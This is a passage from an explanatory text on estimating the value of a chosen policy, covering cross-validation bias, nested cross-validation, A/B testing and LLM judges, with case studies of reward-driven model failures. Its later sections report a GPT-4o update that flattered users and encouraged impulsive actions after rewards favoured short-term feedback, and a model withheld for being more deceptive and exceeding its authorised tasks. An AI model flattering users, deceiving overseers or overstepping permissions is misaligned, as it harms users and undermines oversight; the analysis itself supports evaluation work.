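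The two usual estimators err in opposite directions. The highest observed rate is too high on average, or at best correct. Cross-validation chooses a reply on one part of the data and measures it on another. That measurement is unbiased for the chosen reply, but the choice is sometimes wrong. The expected result is therefore a weighted average of the replies' true values, which can't exceed the highest of them.

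Either error can be the larger. The table shows roughly what the company would get on average from 50 calls about each of two replies:

| True success rates | Value of the best reply | Highest observed rate | Two-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Van Hasselt found the same pattern in simulated advertising. With 1,000 equally good ads and 100 visitors for each, the highest observed click rate overestimated the true rate by more than 15 percentage points, while cross-validation was unbiased. He then spread the true click rates between 2% and 5% and divided 300,000 visitors among the ads. The highest observed rate was the most accurate estimator with 30 ads and the least accurate with 3,000.

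In another test, he fitted polynomials of different degrees to 81 noisy points. The best polynomial had a true mean squared error of 4.34. The lowest cross-validated error had an average bias of only 0.018, while a second layer of cross-validation, meant to correct for choosing the lowest error, was too pessimistic by 0.190.

He suggests calculating both kinds of estimate and trusting them more when they are close. He advises against averaging them because one may be badly biased while the other is nearly correct.

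However, the company only needs to know the value of the policy it's about to use, not the value of the best possible reply. A fresh sample estimates the policy's value without bias. The 0.68 in the table is also correct, but as the average result for a company that chooses its policy using half of its calls.

### Nested cross-validation

When new data are unavailable, an analyst can test the whole process of choosing a model:

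1. Divide the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining data, run ordinary cross-validation for every candidate and pick the one with the lowest error.
3. Refit that candidate on all the remaining data.
4. Measure its error on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the errors.
6. Run steps 2 and 3 on the full dataset to get the final model.

This is *nested cross-validation*. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidates, it takes about 600 fits. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, it is the procedure that the statistician Stone described as assessing a "cross-validatory choice".

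In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) measured how much difference the outer folds make. For each test, they created at least 1,000 artificial datasets, with 40 samples and 6,000 features per dataset, and tuned two kinds of classifier on them. In most of the tests, the two classes didn't differ, so every classifier had a true error of 50%.

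| Classifier and data | Lowest cross-validated error | Nested cross-validation | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids, no real difference | 37.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, no real difference | 41.7% | – | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, 10 features differ | – | 35.3% | 32.0% |

In more than a fifth of the datasets without a real difference, the lowest error was over 20 percentage points too optimistic.

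A likely cause of the 54.2% is that each dataset had 20 samples from each class. Leaving one sample out makes its class the smaller one in the training data, which tilts the classifier slightly towards the wrong answer. Van Hasselt treats the figure as an example of cross-validation's pessimism, and quotes it alongside the 41.7% as though both came from the same classifier. But his own theorem predicts no such bias when all the options are equally good, as they are here. Varma and Simon blame the loss of one training sample, since each outer round trains on 39 samples rather than 40. That can't be the reason, because more training doesn't help when there is nothing to learn.

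Nested cross-validation works only if every choice that uses the outcomes happens inside the outer loop. Varma and Simon describe analysts who picked the most promising genes using all the data and cross-validated only the later steps, which could give estimated errors close to zero on data with no pattern. The choice between kinds of classifier also belongs inside the loop, but *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* warns that including it takes a lot of computation and makes the result hard to interpret, because the average then mixes errors from different methods.

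For the billing assistant, nested cross-validation would remove the bias from choosing among estimators, but rare replies such as e would still carry little weight in the score.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own replies

Suppose the company has refitted estimator A, which now ranks e last, and plans to always send d. It freezes the wording and every other setting, then randomly assigns new customers to receive either d or a reply from the existing mix. A week later, it calls both groups and asks whether their problem is solved. The callers shouldn't know which group a customer is in.

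The company already has plenty of records for the existing mix, but the questions customers ask may have changed since it collected them. Assigning both policies during the same week exposes both groups to any such change.

Let $p_0$ be the success rate of the reference policy and $p_1$ the rate the company expects from the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, it needs this many customers in each group:

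$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The existing mix solves 54.5% of problems, and the company expects d to solve about 70%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.248 + 0.210)/0.155² = 150 customers per group, or 300 calls in total. If 105 customers in the d group and 82 in the other group say their problem is solved, the estimated improvement is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 26. Best-of-5 with the original estimator A would improve on the mix by only 3.9 points, and detecting that would take about 2,500 customers per group.

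The company should choose the number of calls in advance. If it checks the results every day and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, chance will produce a false success more than 5% of the time. It should also record how many customers in each group it can't reach, because people whose problem was solved may be more or less willing to answer.

A language model developer can often use a cheaper design in which both policies answer the same new prompts and raters compare the responses without knowing which policy produced each one. The responses should be drawn at random and come from the exact system that users will receive, including any best-of-n step.

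### Judges that share the estimator's errors

Because people's time is expensive, developers often have another language model judge the responses. This check is useful only if the judge and the estimator make different mistakes, which they may not if both were trained on the same ratings. Afrin and Shihab add that language models tend to favour their own writing, so a judge from the same family as the policy may also be unreliable.

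Even an independent judge makes random errors, which make the estimator look less accurate than it is. Afrin and Shihab show how a second judge can correct this. Let e be the estimator's error on a response, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ the errors of two judges. The estimator's score minus judge 1's score is $e-\eta_1$, because the true value cancels. If the three errors are uncorrelated,

$$\mathrm{Var}(e-\eta_1)=\mathrm{Var}(e)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta_1)$$

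$$\mathrm{Cov}(e-\eta_1,\;e-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

Suppose the estimator's error has a variance of 0.04 and each judge's error has a variance of 0.09. With one judge, the estimator's error variance appears to be 0.13, more than three times its true value. With two judges, the covariance of the estimator's differences from each judge gives the correct 0.04, because the estimator's error is the only part the two differences share.

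However, both judges' errors must be independent of the estimator's. Suppose 0.03 of the estimator's 0.04 error variance comes from overrating apologies, and judge 1 overrates them by the same amount. That part of the error cancels in $e-\eta_1$, so the covariance falls to 0.01 and the estimator's error variance looks four times smaller than it is, even though judge 2 is independent. If the judges share an error only with each other, the estimator looks worse than it is.

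Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend combining measures that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge. The billing company could combine its phone calls with records of whether the customer wrote again about the same bill. A customer who gave up would look like a success in the records, but a phone call would probably reveal the problem. A customer who was only being polite on the phone might well write again, and the records would show that.

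The only evidence that this works comes from simulations, where the two-judge estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625. Real judges are harder to use. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must have been unreliable on the open-ended prompts, but the correlation doesn't show which.

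They also used the covariance to derive a formal guarantee about the selected response, but with 80 pairs of maths answers the guarantee was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

A judge can still reduce the number of calls. The company can have it score thousands of replies, then call a random sample of the customers who received them. The outcomes from those calls are used to correct the judge's average, much as the doubly robust estimator corrects a reward estimator. This saves at most a quarter of the calls if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real outcomes, and up to about four fifths if the correlation is 0.9.

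### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing a policy on a fresh sample of real users can also repeat an estimator's error if the test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this happening with the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using customer feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

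Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy.

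OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

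The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are close to what the new reward signal measured. Users who enjoy flattery would raise both the reward and the test result, so a larger A/B test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from the same week, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

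Later research supports this explanation. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on experiments that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues ran with 2,405 people. A single sycophantic conversation reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28%, yet users consistently preferred sycophantic models.

OpenAI's explanation is less certain than its timeline, because the company called it an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. It has since said that behavioural problems can block a launch even when A/B results are good, and that it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI could also have checked the testers' doubts by counting how often the old and new versions endorsed a plainly bad plan, a measure that doesn't depend on whether users enjoyed the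 answer.

### Two cases from 2026

A less serious example also began with a reward for style. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of this behavior to a reward for the optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored responses that mentioned the creatures higher than other responses to the same task.

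The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The increase also spread to responses without that personality, probably because later training reused text the models had written. Users and employees noticed the change, but it hadn't shown up as a drop in evaluation scores. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had started training GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins unusually often.

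This habit was mostly harmless, but an average quality score could just as easily miss a more damaging one. A developer can look for such habits by having people read examples of the words and types of response that have become much more common during training.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded the scope of its authorised tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at completing complex tasks. The new model would therefore have scored better on a test of task completion alone, but OpenAI also measured whether it stayed within its permissions and accurately described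 what it had done. The reports don't establish that a faulty reward caused the problem, and OpenAI plans to investigate.
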